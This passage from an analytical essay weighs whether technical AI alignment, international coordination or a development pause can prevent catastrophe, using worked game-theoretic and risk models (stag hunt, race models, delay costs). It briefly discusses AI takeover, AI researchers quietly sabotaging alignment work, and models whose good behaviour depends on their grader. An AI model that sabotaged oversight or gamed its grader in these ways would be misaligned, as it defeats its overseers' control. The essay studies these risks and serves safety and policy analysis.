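None of this makes alignment a bad idea. Suppose, with invented figures, that it lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 40% to 5% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 15%. If the two can't both happen, alignment cuts the total risk from 42% to 20%, which is a large improvement but still a very high risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't estimate these probabilities, and they call their conclusion speculative.

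They think governance measures are more likely to reduce both risks at once. Their examples include outside risk assessments before release, legal liability for harm, checks on who is buying access, and steps to reduce competitive pressure. A rule that halved both risks in the example would bring the total to 10%. They also expect such measures to matter more for misuse than for a sudden takeover, since rules and oversight can restrain people but may do little against a hostile system already more powerful than its overseers.

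The leading company might be careful and well-meaning, as a defender of relying on alignment alone might argue, but the plan then depends on the character of a few executives and on their ability to keep everyone else from getting control of the system. Outside checks on the company would make it safer to rely on both, but those checks are institutional rather than technical.

### Many aligned systems at once

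Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, distinguishes aligning one AI system with one user from aligning many systems with a whole society. Aligning one system with one user could still leave a small group with all the power, or many groups at war. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he describes scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single person or machine is the cause. In one, automated companies trade more and more with one another until they can operate without outside input.

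Critics of these stories object that the systems in them are misaligned in the ordinary sense. They say an aligned company would also automate and trade, but its profits would go to its shareholders, who could spend them on whatever people need. They see no reason why machines that served their owners would continue with something that ruined all of those owners.

They might do so for the same reason the two fishing crews keep fishing. Suppose ten firms each have an AI adviser that faithfully serves its owner. A firm that stops having people review its decisions gains 3, but the resulting mistakes make every firm, including that one, lose 1. Each adviser correctly tells its owner that dropping the reviews brings a net gain of 2, whatever the others do. When all ten drop them, each gains 3 and loses 10, so every firm is 7 worse off.

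Capable advisers would probably notice this and propose an agreement, which is the critics' best reply. But then the agreement would save the firms, and the advisers' alignment would only have made them willing to look for one. Each firm would also have to believe that the others will keep it. Großmann reports that Anthropic has written that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning individual systems.

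He also cites experiments on groups of AI agents. In one, by Shen and colleagues (2026), organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics, although all the agents used models trained to follow the same written principles. As he says, the evidence is limited because none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

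Some harms can occur even when no one makes a bad decision. Public bodies that invite comments or applications have long relied on the time it takes to write one to limit how many they receive. If every citizen's AI assistant drafts a polite and accurate submission in seconds, the office that has to read them may stop functioning.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. As AI replaces human work, that reason weakens, and people could gradually lose influence without any AI system seizing power.

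The main doubt is whether the decline would go unopposed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in such scenarios and notes that the scenarios share an assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A slow decline would also give people time to notice and object, and they could ask their own aligned assistants to help. Whether objecting would work depends on how much power people still had by then, so the argument is strongest for societies that wait a long time to object.

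One could still argue that alignment techniques would be enough alone if a single aligned system were powerful enough to overrule the rest, since competition between many systems could not then go wrong. But it would matter far more who controlled that system. Spreading AI among many owners reduces the danger that one owner abuses it, but increases the danger that their systems do harm together. Alignment techniques don't determine how widely to spread AI.

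### Whether alignment can be defined or guaranteed

Großmann goes further and argues that no one can finish solving alignment. He objects to the common view, which he also finds among critics of AI development, that the world could pause development until researchers have solved alignment and then safely resume.

He argues that alignment is hard to define because human values vary between people, conflict and change, and AI systems may change them. Widespread use of AI could, for instance, make people more willing to let AI decide things, and so alter the standard by which they judge it. Defining misalignment by its results doesn't help, because an AI that invented a useful method in 2000 would look aligned at the time and misaligned decades later if the method turned out to cause great harm.

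One reply is to align systems with principles that a fair process produces, which avoids finding the one right set of values. Großmann accepts that this is better but says it moves the difficulty to deciding what counts as fair. The defender of the single-company plan can also aim only for technical alignment, which needs no theory of human values. But the objection still applies to whatever the company does next, because protecting everyone involves choosing between their interests.

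Großmann argues against guarantees because, for sufficiently general systems, checking whether behavior will always meet some requirement is undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. Such results concern the worst case. For example, no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers can easily tell that many particular programs do. Großmann acknowledges this limitation but defends the worst case as the right standard for a general guarantee. A company might still be able to get strong evidence about one particular system, which is all the plan requires.

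Großmann's point about scale is more troubling for the plan. If a system fails seriously once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails seriously a thousand times a day. Copies of a system may also share a fault, and one failure can cause others. A company could therefore have very good alignment by any ordinary standard and still need people to monitor its system, report failures and repair the damage. Großmann concludes that technical alignment should complement institutions, not replace them. His evidence supports this conclusion better than the first half of his title, since many problems that nobody can solve in general have solutions good enough to use.

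### Two problems or one

People who argue that alignment is insufficient can easily end up arguing that it deserves less work, and Casper leans that way in his post. He argues that alignment could be sufficient only if the combined effects of many systems caused no catastrophe and the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubts both, and wants the field to prioritize government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters. He adds that progress on alignment can speed up AI development and make misuse more harmful.

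Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied under Casper's post that it conflated the claim that the technical problem is easy or already solved with the claim that institutions are unprepared. Byrnes rejects the first claim, accepts the second, and thinks they belonged in separate posts. He compares the situation to the laboratory at Wuhan that, he says, studied dangerous viruses under inadequate precautions. He argues that the laboratory's failure to use the best protective equipment doesn't show that inventing the equipment was a waste of time. In his view, some people should improve the equipment and make it cheap, others should press laboratories to use it, and others should argue against doing some experiments at all.

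Byrnes thinks that to avoid catastrophe, humanity must either never build superintelligence, or both find adequate safety practices and make sure that everyone relevant follows them. If these three things are independent and have probabilities A, B and C, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is A + (1 − A) × B × C. With invented values of 0.1 for A and 0.5 each for B and C, it is 32.5%. Either perfect safety practices or perfect compliance alone would raise it to 55%, but reaching 100% would take both.

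Casper answered that he did not object to alignment solutions existing, but thought leading companies gave them more attention than their usefulness justified. He also said that people are more likely than not already good enough at alignment. In the formula, that makes B close to 1, so nearly all the remaining gain comes from compliance, which is why he gives it priority. Bengio and colleagues' finding that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents gives him some support. The 2026 experiments on reward-seeking weaken his case, since they suggest that a familiar training method can make a model's good behavior depend on its grader. Byrnes expects future systems to be much harder to align than present ones, and if he is right, success with today's models is weak evidence about B.

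Another participant in the same discussion defended something closer to the single-company plan. They argued that people who could control or align very powerful AI would face a completely different coordination problem, because being smarter solves most such problems. Today's institutional difficulties would then matter for a few decades at most. Casper thought the disagreement depended on whether AI will become so powerful that ordinary institutions inevitably lose control, which he thinks is unlikely.

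This is the most defensible version of the claim that alignment could be enough, since it accepts that people will need to coordinate and predicts that this will become easier after alignment succeeds. Its weak point is the period before coordination becomes easier. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's account, and open-weight models follow within about a year. A company that succeeded first would have that long to confirm its system was aligned, keep it secure and build defences that worked against everyone else's systems. It might manage without an agreement if it had a lead of several years, but with only a few months it would probably need its rivals to wait.

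## Whether coordination could be enough alone

If every developer stopped for good, instead of pausing for a few months, nobody would have to solve alignment. A critic of interpretability research used this to argue that coordination deserves far more effort than it gets. The critic's reasoning was that enough coordination would stop anyone from building dangerous AI, so people would survive, but no amount of interpretability would ensure this. A company might learn to interpret its own system completely, and a careless rival could still build a dangerous one without checking it.

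This is hard to fault as a claim about what would be enough. But it leaves open how far off that level of coordination is, and what an agreement achieves if it falls short. A deal that covers nine developers out of ten, or lasts three years, may only postpone the same dangerous system. The critic didn't conclude that people should abandon technical work, and treated a pause as the goal to adopt if alignment made no significant progress. They also wanted technical researchers to help governments, for example by testing models for dangerous capabilities.

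### The case for stopping first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, goes further. It worked on alignment for most of its history but turned towards policy and public communication from 2023. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the field is on course to build superintelligence with little or no understanding of how such systems work and no robust way to steer them. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development on demand, and eventually to use it to halt development worldwide. Researchers might then need decades before development could safely resume.

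They rate this path against three others:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Middling |
| The US government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies continue with light regulation | High | High | Middling | Middling |
| Countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage | Middling | Low | High | Middling |

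These judgments come from people who favor the first row, and they assume that governments manage to set up the halt. Barnett and Scher themselves list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's best-known writers, call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. In 2024 MIRI reported their view that people should not attempt technical alignment at humanity's present level of intelligence. They would first make some people much smarter and have those people work on alignment. Yudkowsky has also supported interpretability research, so his position may be less absolute. Even under this plan, coordination is not quite enough alone, because someone still has to solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence.

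This justifies giving up technical work now only if superintelligence built soon would probably be fatal, today's researchers could not align it in time, governments could stop its development for as long as the smarter people needed, and technical work would add too little in the meantime. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) takes the danger as seriously as they do. He argues that if people can survive some realistic scenarios only by restraining AI, anyone who admits this and still opposes restraint is in effect planning to die in those scenarios. But he is not confident that alignment is out of reach, and he doubts that a stop could last for decades.

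### Why a stop would probably end

Governments can mobilise on an enormous scale when they are frightened enough. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion dollars in today's money. Carlsmith accepts the comparison and adds that dismissing cooperation with China as hopeless can make that cooperation fail. Advanced AI also currently needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which depend on a few suppliers, and a large coalition could make use of that dependence.

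Algorithms are much harder to control, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developers paused and a secret project continued with a tenth of their computing power, it would need 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months, to make up the difference. With a hundredth of their computing power, it would need 53 months. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the project with a tenth might need anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years.

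A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again. A coalition could also lower the permitted amount of computing power as algorithms improve. Carlsmith thinks a large, committed coalition could hold for at least a few years. He is much less hopeful about decades, partly because a new government may leave an agreement that its predecessor signed.

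Current politics are less promising. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when several AI executives backed a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump rejected it and the Chinese side called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei wants a slower pace but calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable".

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not manage it alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the American lead allowed.

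The value of a temporary stop depends on what people learn during it. After a four-year stop without safety research, developers would resume the same race knowing no more about safety, and possibly with more competitors.

### Greenlighting

Someone also has to decide, by an agreed standard, when the next step in AI development may go ahead, which is called greenlighting. Carlsmith would prefer a rule that applies again at each new level of capability and that can realistically be met. He thinks it misleading to picture one long pause in which researchers solve the problem before everyone resumes at full speed. The standard might also have to change with circumstances. If an unapproved project were catching up, regulators might reasonably let a careful developer proceed on weaker evidence than they would otherwise want.

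Diplomats cannot supply such a standard by themselves. They can agree that an AI model must be safe enough, but developers need alignment science to make it so, and regulators need risk evaluation to check whether they have succeeded. The government in the three pillars model failed because it lacked both. It held back for a decade and then persuaded itself that its system was aligned.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom imagines a regulator that doesn't know how dangerous a new system is but can test it from time to time. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk of catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, one with a 20% risk 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. The tests therefore expose terrible systems but can hardly separate a bad one from a mediocre one.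 Even these poor tests help, though. In one of his scenarios, testing cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk at launch only from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk from 20.2% to 17.3%.

The institutions for this are familiar within one country. A company would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its next step is safe, to a regulator that doesn't compete with it. Secrecy makes the same arrangement harder between rival powers. A safety case for an advanced model may reveal how to build it, and American officials would assume that whatever they showed an international body with Chinese staff would reach China's projects, including any secret ones. Carlsmith considers this one of the most serious obstacles to an international agreement that allows progress to resume.

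No such standard exists yet, even for voluntary slowdowns. Amodei has said he will extend Anthropic's six-week delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that the company alone decides what "satisfied" means. Amodei's legislative proposals would partly answer this objection, since government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one.

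Without a standard for approving further development, a halt can end too early, when a government loses patience, or never end. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that a brief moratorium might harden into a permanent ban, especially if a popular movement had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. People who think nobody should ever build it would welcome such a ban, but most advocates of a halt, including Barnett and Scher, want development to resume eventually.

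### What delay costs

Safe superintelligence might cure diseases and protect civilisation from other dangers. Carlsmith therefore asks whether a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI enough to justify postponing those benefits. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. For dangers to civilisation other than AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, he assumes a risk of 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks completely, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whether one counts the dangers to civilisation or the yearly deaths.

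Suppose a year's pause for research lowers the chance that superintelligence kills everyone from 20% to 18%. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 160 million lives in expectation, more than the 60 million people who die during the year. The 2-point reduction is also twenty times the danger to civilisation from a year's delay, which is about 0.1 points. But if the risk is already down to 1% and another year would remove a tenth of it, the reduction only just offsets that danger, and it saves 8 million lives in expectation while 60 million people die. For this reason Carlsmith disagrees with advocates who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes.

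Bostrom is much more impatient. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease considering risky surgery, because everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching it at once raises average life expectancy even if the chance that it kills everyone is as high as 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. This calculation compares launching now only with never launching, and he then asks how long to wait if waiting makes the launch safer.

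How long to wait before launching superintelligence depends on how fast research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and each year of research removes a tenth of what remains, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting 9.4 years. If each year removes half, it recommends 3.9 years, because the risk becomes low sooner. Very slow progress also favors an early launch in most cases, because waiting achieves little. If the risk starts at 1%, the paper recommends launching immediately unless progress is extraordinarily fast.

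A later version assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. The risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% a year for five years, and at 2% a year after that. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. The remaining risk would be about 26%, and few people would accept an operation that risky unless they were already dying.

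To see what separates the two analyses, take the example of a 50% risk from which each year removes a tenth, and change only the background risk. In a simplified version of the model, with b for the yearly background risk and P for the current chance of catastrophe at launch, another year's wait pays as long as P falls during that year by more than:

b × (1 − P)

The factor 1 − P is there because someone who dies while waiting loses only the chance that the launch would have gone well.

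| What the delay costs | Background risk | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive, Bostrom's rate | 2.5% a year | 9 years | 19% |
| Deaths of people now alive, Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% a year | 19 years | 7% |
| Other threats to civilisation, Carlsmith's rate | 0.1% a year | 38 years | 1% |

Part of the difference comes from a dispute about death rates. Bostrom gets an annual rate of 2.5% by dividing one by 40 years of remaining life, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 0.78% a year. But the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age during a long delay, so the best delay for them in this example probably lies between 9 and 19 years.

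The larger difference is over whose interests count. Bostrom deliberately counts only people now alive, and says that a full judgment would have to include other considerations. A long delay means that people now alive die before the benefits arrive, while future generations lose little as long as civilisation survives the delay. On Bostrom's later schedule, in which safety research becomes very slow, launching after 1.3 years is best for people now alive, but by the simplified rule, someone who cared only about civilisation's survival would wait nearly 80. Carlsmith gives future people a lot of weight and concludes that a well-coordinated world would delay for at least a few years, perhaps considerably longer.

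The background risk may also change during the wait. Weaker AI might help terrorists make biological weapons, which would make delay riskier, or it might help doctors, which would make delay safer. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a reply to Scott Alexander, argues that the problems he fears in a world without AI progress come nowhere near a 50% chance of death or dystopia within a century. A 50% chance over a century would be about 0.7% a year, seven times Carlsmith's figure, and would reduce the 38 years in the table to about 20.

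The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. Yet the earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found, to its author's surprise, that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble from humanity's point of view. It also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, a technique that cuts the risk from 60% to 30% might persuade such an actor to launch now instead of waiting.

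### Power, rivals, backlash and overhang

Carlsmith worries most that strong coordination would concentrate power. National regulators need not do so, since an aviation authority can ground an aircraft without owning any. Countries have no neutral authority above them, so plans tend towards a single joint AI project or one country powerful enough to force the others to comply. Critics point out that inspectors can control uranium without monitoring people who use electricity, but AI chips have so many legitimate uses that controlling them means monitoring many people. Detecting secret research on algorithms would take far more surveillance still.

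Racing can concentrate power too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that, while AI is improving very fast, a group could use moderately capable systems to seize a country or an AI company. The group would then control the superintelligence that came later, so others could not use it to restore the balance. Restraint might give societies time to strengthen their checks on power, and negotiators could divide oversight among several bodies or give an agreement an expiry date. Carlsmith warns, though, that power may become more concentrated during a pause, whereas technical knowledge rarely goes backwards. The objection that coordination concentrates power is therefore strongest against attempts to police every researcher for decades, much weaker against a limit of a few years on the largest training runs, and weakest against a company that slows down only as far as its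 own lead allows.

Strong coordination might also favor authoritarian states. Amodei argues that declining to build AI may leave it to them, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would combine a slowdown with restrictions on China's access to chips and stronger protection against theft. A treaty could in principle keep everyone at their current level, but greenlighting would still tend to spread the leader's methods. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit this risk. It matters less if a race would probably end in loss of control, since the leading democracy would then gain little by winning. But if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, giving up the lead could be a grave mistake.

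A badly timed attempt could also provoke a backlash. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes several ways this might happen:

- Governments pause too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse to pause later when it would help.
- Campaigners demand a pause, nobody listens, no disaster follows, and the public stops believing their warnings.
- AI companies close ranks, play down the risk and push safety researchers aside.

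Even a failed campaign might lead governments to fund safety research as a milder alternative. The danger of raising a false alarm is a reason to prepare the means of stopping before using them, as both Carlsmith and MIRI's researchers recommend. Governments could then wait for clearer evidence and still be able to act when it came.

The last of these objections concerns overhang, the computing power and ideas that build up during a pause and that developers put to use all at once when it ends. If algorithms kept improving at Carlsmith's rate, the computing power needed for a given result would halve three times in two years. A developer that resumed with the same chips could do what would have taken eight times as many before the pause, and the world would have had no experience of the systems in between. Repeated greenlighting reduces the problem, because developers would have to stop for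 approval at each level on the way up. Limiting chip production or algorithmic research would reduce it further, but would require intrusive controls that make a concentration of power more likely.

### What research a slowdown should allow

An agreement that stopped all AI research would be the easiest to describe and perhaps to enforce. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to wanting one, since they would use the time to make people smarter. Carlsmith expects any method that depends on living brains to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop it, and the enhanced people would have to grow up or adapt and then do the research at human speed. Copying human brains in software might be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. He adds that enhanced people might seek power themselves.

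A less strict agreement would let human researchers study the models that already exist. The Indian Express reports that Amodei calls these models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith agrees that such research is worth doing, but thinks human researchers are too few and too slow to solve the problem if it is hard. Kokotajlo suspected that even a decade would not give them enough time.

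Carlsmith would make the main purpose of a slowdown automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work. The negotiators would then have to leave researchers enough chips and sufficiently capable models, both of which a slowdown restricts. Someone would also have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Anthropic already faces this second problem on a small scale. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it exempts alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches complains that the company draws that line for itself.

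People who agree about the danger can disagree about whether coordination is enough alone because they expect slowdowns of different lengths, as the formula for finding an alignment method in time shows. Suppose human researchers would need ten years on average, and AI researchers would cut that to two. If a slowdown can last four years, human researchers have a 33% chance of success and AI researchers 86%. Automation is then the better choice unless the chance that the AI researchers cause a disaster or quietly sabotage the work exceeds about 62%. If a slowdown can last thirty years, human researchers have a 95% chance of success, and automation is worth it only if the chance of disaster or sabotage is below 5%. The case for keeping AI out of alignment research is therefore much stronger for someone who expects governments to hold firm for decades than for someone who expects four years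 at most.

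## How racing changes the effect of safety research

A slowdown lasts only as long as the countries or companies in it would rather keep to it than leave. Alignment research changes what they would gain by leaving. If it makes a hasty launch less dangerous, someone may be more willing to launch hastily, which could put everyone at greater risk. Whether this happens depends on what kind of standoff the rivals are in.

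### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The two fishing crews are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting (going out) whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Trust doesn't help them, because a crew that is sure the other will stay in port still gains by going out. Only something that changes the payoffs, like their deposits, will keep both in port.

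In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only if both wait for it, while either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best by doing what they expect the other to do. Waiting together and chasing hares are both stable outcomes, because neither hunter gains by switching alone. To reach the better outcome, the hunters need only good reason to expect each other to wait, not a penalty for chasing hares.

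Many people describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a consultant's preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) argues that it is one and that coordination will be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. Carlsmith thinks the comparison can make the situation look harder than it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would want to rush ahead even if its rival had stopped. But if rushing might well kill everyone, a country whose rival has stopped may prefer to stop too.

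### A worked example

Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. Each believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. They can't both be the safer builder, but each acts on its own belief.

Comparing the choices also requires values for the futures in which people survive. Carlsmith gives none, so these are invented for illustration: 1 for a future the country leads, 0.4 for one its rival leads, 0.7 for a shared one, and 0 for extinction. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

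| Value to the country choosing | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Hold back | 0.63 | 0.16 |

If the rival holds back, rushing gives a 50% chance of a future worth 1, for an expected value of 0.50. Holding back gives a 90% chance of a shared future worth 0.7, for an expected value of 0.63. If the rival rushes, holding back gives a 40% chance of a future worth 0.4, for an expected value of 0.16. Rushing as well gives an even chance of 0.50 or 0.16, which averages 0.33.

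Each country therefore does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt. Holding back is the better choice for a country that is more than about 57% confident its rival will do the same. This is why Carlsmith warns that mistrust can be self-fulfilling. A government that keeps announcing that its rival will never stop makes that rival less confident that the government itself will hold back, and so more likely to rush.

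The result depends on the numbers. Carlsmith notes that if a second hasty project adds its own danger, the only stable outcome may be for both to hold back. Suppose both projects are completed, each can cause extinction independently, and the survivors have an even chance of living under either leader. Rushing against a rushing rival is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14, compared with 0.16 for holding back.

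Hostility has the opposite effect. If a country regards a future led by its rival as no better than extinction, and a shared future as worth 0.5, then even when the rival has stopped, holding back is worth 0.45 and rushing is worth 0.50. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems unacceptable. Some leaders may not believe in the danger at all. Carlsmith points out that such leaders would rush whatever anyone else did and wouldn't want a mutual slowdown, so neither game describes them.

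### How partial progress can undo restraint

Now suppose that alignment research cuts the risk of a hasty launch from 50% to 20%, and that both countries have the new technique.

| Value after the research | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Hold back | 0.63 | 0.32 |

Rushing is now better whatever the rival does, so both rush. Yet both would prefer mutual restraint to a race, since restraint is worth 0.63 to each and a race is worth 0.56. The research has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and the risk of extinction has risen from 10% to 20%.

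Restraint breaks down once the risk of a hasty launch falls below 37%, because rushing against a restrained rival is then worth more than the 0.63 from holding back. The research would probably make a careful launch safer too, but even if it removed all the risk from holding back, restraint would be worth only 0.70 and would still break down once the risk of rushing fell below 30%.

The risk also depends on whether the countries share the technique. If only one country had it, that country would rush, and its rival would do better by racing with its old methods than by staying out. Each would be equally likely to win, so the risk would be about 35%, halfway between 20% with the technique and 50% without it.

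A penalty for breaking an agreement can restore restraint. If the expected penalty exceeds 0.17 (0.80 minus 0.63), a country will hold back as long as it expects its rival to. If the penalty applies only when people survive, it has to exceed about 0.21, because a fifth of the time nobody would be left to collect it. Even then, the countries are only back in a stag hunt. Holding back is the better choice against a rival that rushes only if the expected penalty exceeds 0.24. Before the research, the countries needed only confidence in each other, but now they also need a penalty that both believe in. Partial technical progress can therefore increase the need for credible commitments.

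The example doesn't show that alignment research is harmful. If the countries were going to race anyway, the research cuts the risk from about 55% to 20%. It raises the overall risk only if the chance that restraint would otherwise have held was above about 78%, and nothing in the politics of late 2026 suggests a figure that high. Further progress also removes the problem, because once the risk of a hasty launch is below 10%, even a race is safer than restraint was at the start. The dangerous range is between 37% and 10%, where launching has become tempting but a race is still riskier than restraint was.

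### Safer haste and cheaper caution

Published models of AI races use different assumptions, and they suggest that the effect of safety research depends on the kind of progress it makes.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success somewhere in between, depending on how hostile the teams are.

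The researchers find that risk falls when capability counts for more than corner-cutting and when teams are less hostile. In most cases it also falls when there are fewer teams. For teams with a maximum capability of 2 that regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
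| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Every team in this model builds AI, so safety research can't lead any of them to end a pause. Cutting the alignment tax, the amount that safety slows a team down, has the same effect as making capability count for more. Halving the tax is equivalent to doubling the maximum capability. With five teams that know nothing, this lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

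*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) separates progress in capability from progress in safety. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed. If the leading firm exceeds the safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The paper compares racing at full speed with pacing, in which the firms keep to the safe level once neither is ahead.

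With the paper's example values and a safe level that rises at half the firms' top speed, the outcome depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous it is to race beyond the safe level. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can be stable, and above 1 only pacing is. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.7. Research that makes running ahead less dangerous, lowering the hazard to 0.45, leaves only racing stable. If research also makes the safe level rise at four fifths of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and only pacing is stable. A firm then gains less by racing, because the safe level is rising almost as fast as the firm could go.

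Research that makes rushing less dangerous can encourage a race, while research that makes careful development faster or cheaper discourages one. Most real techniques probably do some of both. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety progress happens without either firm paying for it. They find that firms already far above the safe level may keep racing, even when pacing would have been stable from a better starting point.

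For two rival states, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe four possible situations:

- In "Safe Harmony", both states prefer to pause whatever the other does.
- In "Trust", each prefers to pause if the other does, as in a stag hunt.
- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Subversion", the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it.

If racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing brings none, which situation the states are in depends mostly on how bad they think a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely.

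In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the paper's formula makes a mutual pause stable if both states think a loss of control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If research cut the risk of racing from 15% to 5%, the required ratio would rise to 2.9. In the formula, the safer racer is also slower; if it kept its full speed, the required ratio would rise to 6.8. States that put the ratio at 2 would go from "Trust" to "Preemption", much as in the worked example. Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more feasible because people increasingly fear losing control, but good news from alignment researchers would work against that trend.

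### When companies spend the safety gain

Companies that are already racing may use safer methods to take more risk. Suppose a company accepts a 10% risk and can reach a performance of 50 at that risk. A safety breakthrough cuts the risk at 50 to 4%, so the company pushes performance up to 60, where the risk is 10% again. Economists call this risk compensation. Seat belts and bicycle helmets can have the same effect, though the extra risk-taking usually cancels only part of the benefit.

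Competition can make the effect much stronger, as a 2022 model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe shows. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, every company in the model trades safety against performance, and a safety breakthrough can lead them all to raise performance until the benefit is gone. The exception is a company already at its performance boundary, where further gains are prohibitively expensive. Such a company can't trade the extra safety for performance, so a breakthrough always reduces its risk. Small improvements may therefore help most with reckless companies, while only large improvements are sure to help with moderately careful ones.

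In the model, a breakthrough can also raise total risk, but only if the improvement works equally well at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice. Risk rises more easily in the worked example because the countries have only two choices and start from a slowdown. Among companies already racing, risk compensation is more likely to offset a safety gain than to raise total risk.

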